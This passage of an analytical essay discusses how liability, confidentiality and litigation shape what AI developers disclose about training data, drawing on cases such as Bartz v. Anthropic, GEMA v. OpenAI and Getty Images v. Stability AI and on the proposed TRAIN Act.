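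A developer that licensed or bought all its training data faces much less copyright risk. Alsup's ruling may widen that group. If other courts agree that a company may scan and train on books it has bought, companies that do so can disclose it at little legal risk. Legal safety cannot fully explain what Anthropic disclosed, however, because it seems to have mentioned its bought books in the EU but not in California, and both statements came after the ruling.

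Liability can also encourage honesty. The FTC could act against Everalbum partly because the company had made a specific statement about face recognition that the agency considered false. A company that fears similar action can avoid it by telling the truth or by saying very little, and the statements in California suggest that many say little. Vagueness is less useful when a forum can ask follow-up questions. In Bartz, Anthropic had to produce its records whether or not they harmed its defence, and a judge could have penalised it for refusing.

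Confidentiality reduces some of the risks of disclosure for developers. The secure rooms in the copyright suits protected trade secrets from competitors, but they still let the plaintiffs' lawyers search the data for evidence against the companies. An inspector who reported only to a regulator would create less risk of a private lawsuit, but authors would then depend on the regulator to act for them.

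### Disputes that nobody could start

These disputes all came to light because someone had a lead or had the power to act without one, so court records are a poor guide to how developers generally behave.

Suppose 40 developers train on pirated books, and ten of them publish a clue that they did. Authors sue eight of those ten and, after a leak, one of the other 30. Eight of the nine defendants would then have disclosed something. Someone who studied only the lawsuits might conclude that developers who disclose more are more likely to use pirated books, though the 30 silent developers used them too and 29 of them were never sued.

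Many people who may have a claim cannot tell whether they do. Kochetkov cites a survey of artists for the UK government in which 22% said that AI developers had used their work, and 63% were unsure. The second figure shows how many would have to start by guessing, but it does not measure undiscovered copying, because the unsure group will include people whose work nobody used.

Outsiders can sometimes find their own evidence. In the German case *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the music rights society GEMA prompted the public system and established, without any disclosure from the developer, that a model had memorised song lyrics. This works best for texts that a model has memorised almost word for word, such as popular songs, and would help few authors of obscure novels. Other claims fail because they depend on a fact that only the developer knows. The photo agency Getty Images claimed that Stability AI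 had infringed copyright by training its model, but abandoned the claim because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The English court therefore never decided whether the training was lawful.

Money also affects which disputes reach a court. The writers who sued in Bartz could attract large law firms because statutory damages were high and one case could cover half a million works. A person whose address appears in a training set cannot offer lawyers a comparable sum. The workers who label data do not appear in any of these cases, although journalists have reported on their working conditions. Their employer is often a subcontractor in another country, and a court hearing a copyright claim has no reason to ask what the subcontractor pays them.

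Some of these gaps would close if people could ask questions before suing. The TRAIN Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let copyright owners subpoena records that identify their works. The novelist could use it if she still owned her copyright, but many authors have transferred theirs to a publisher. The bill would not help the data workers, who are complaining about pay and treatment.
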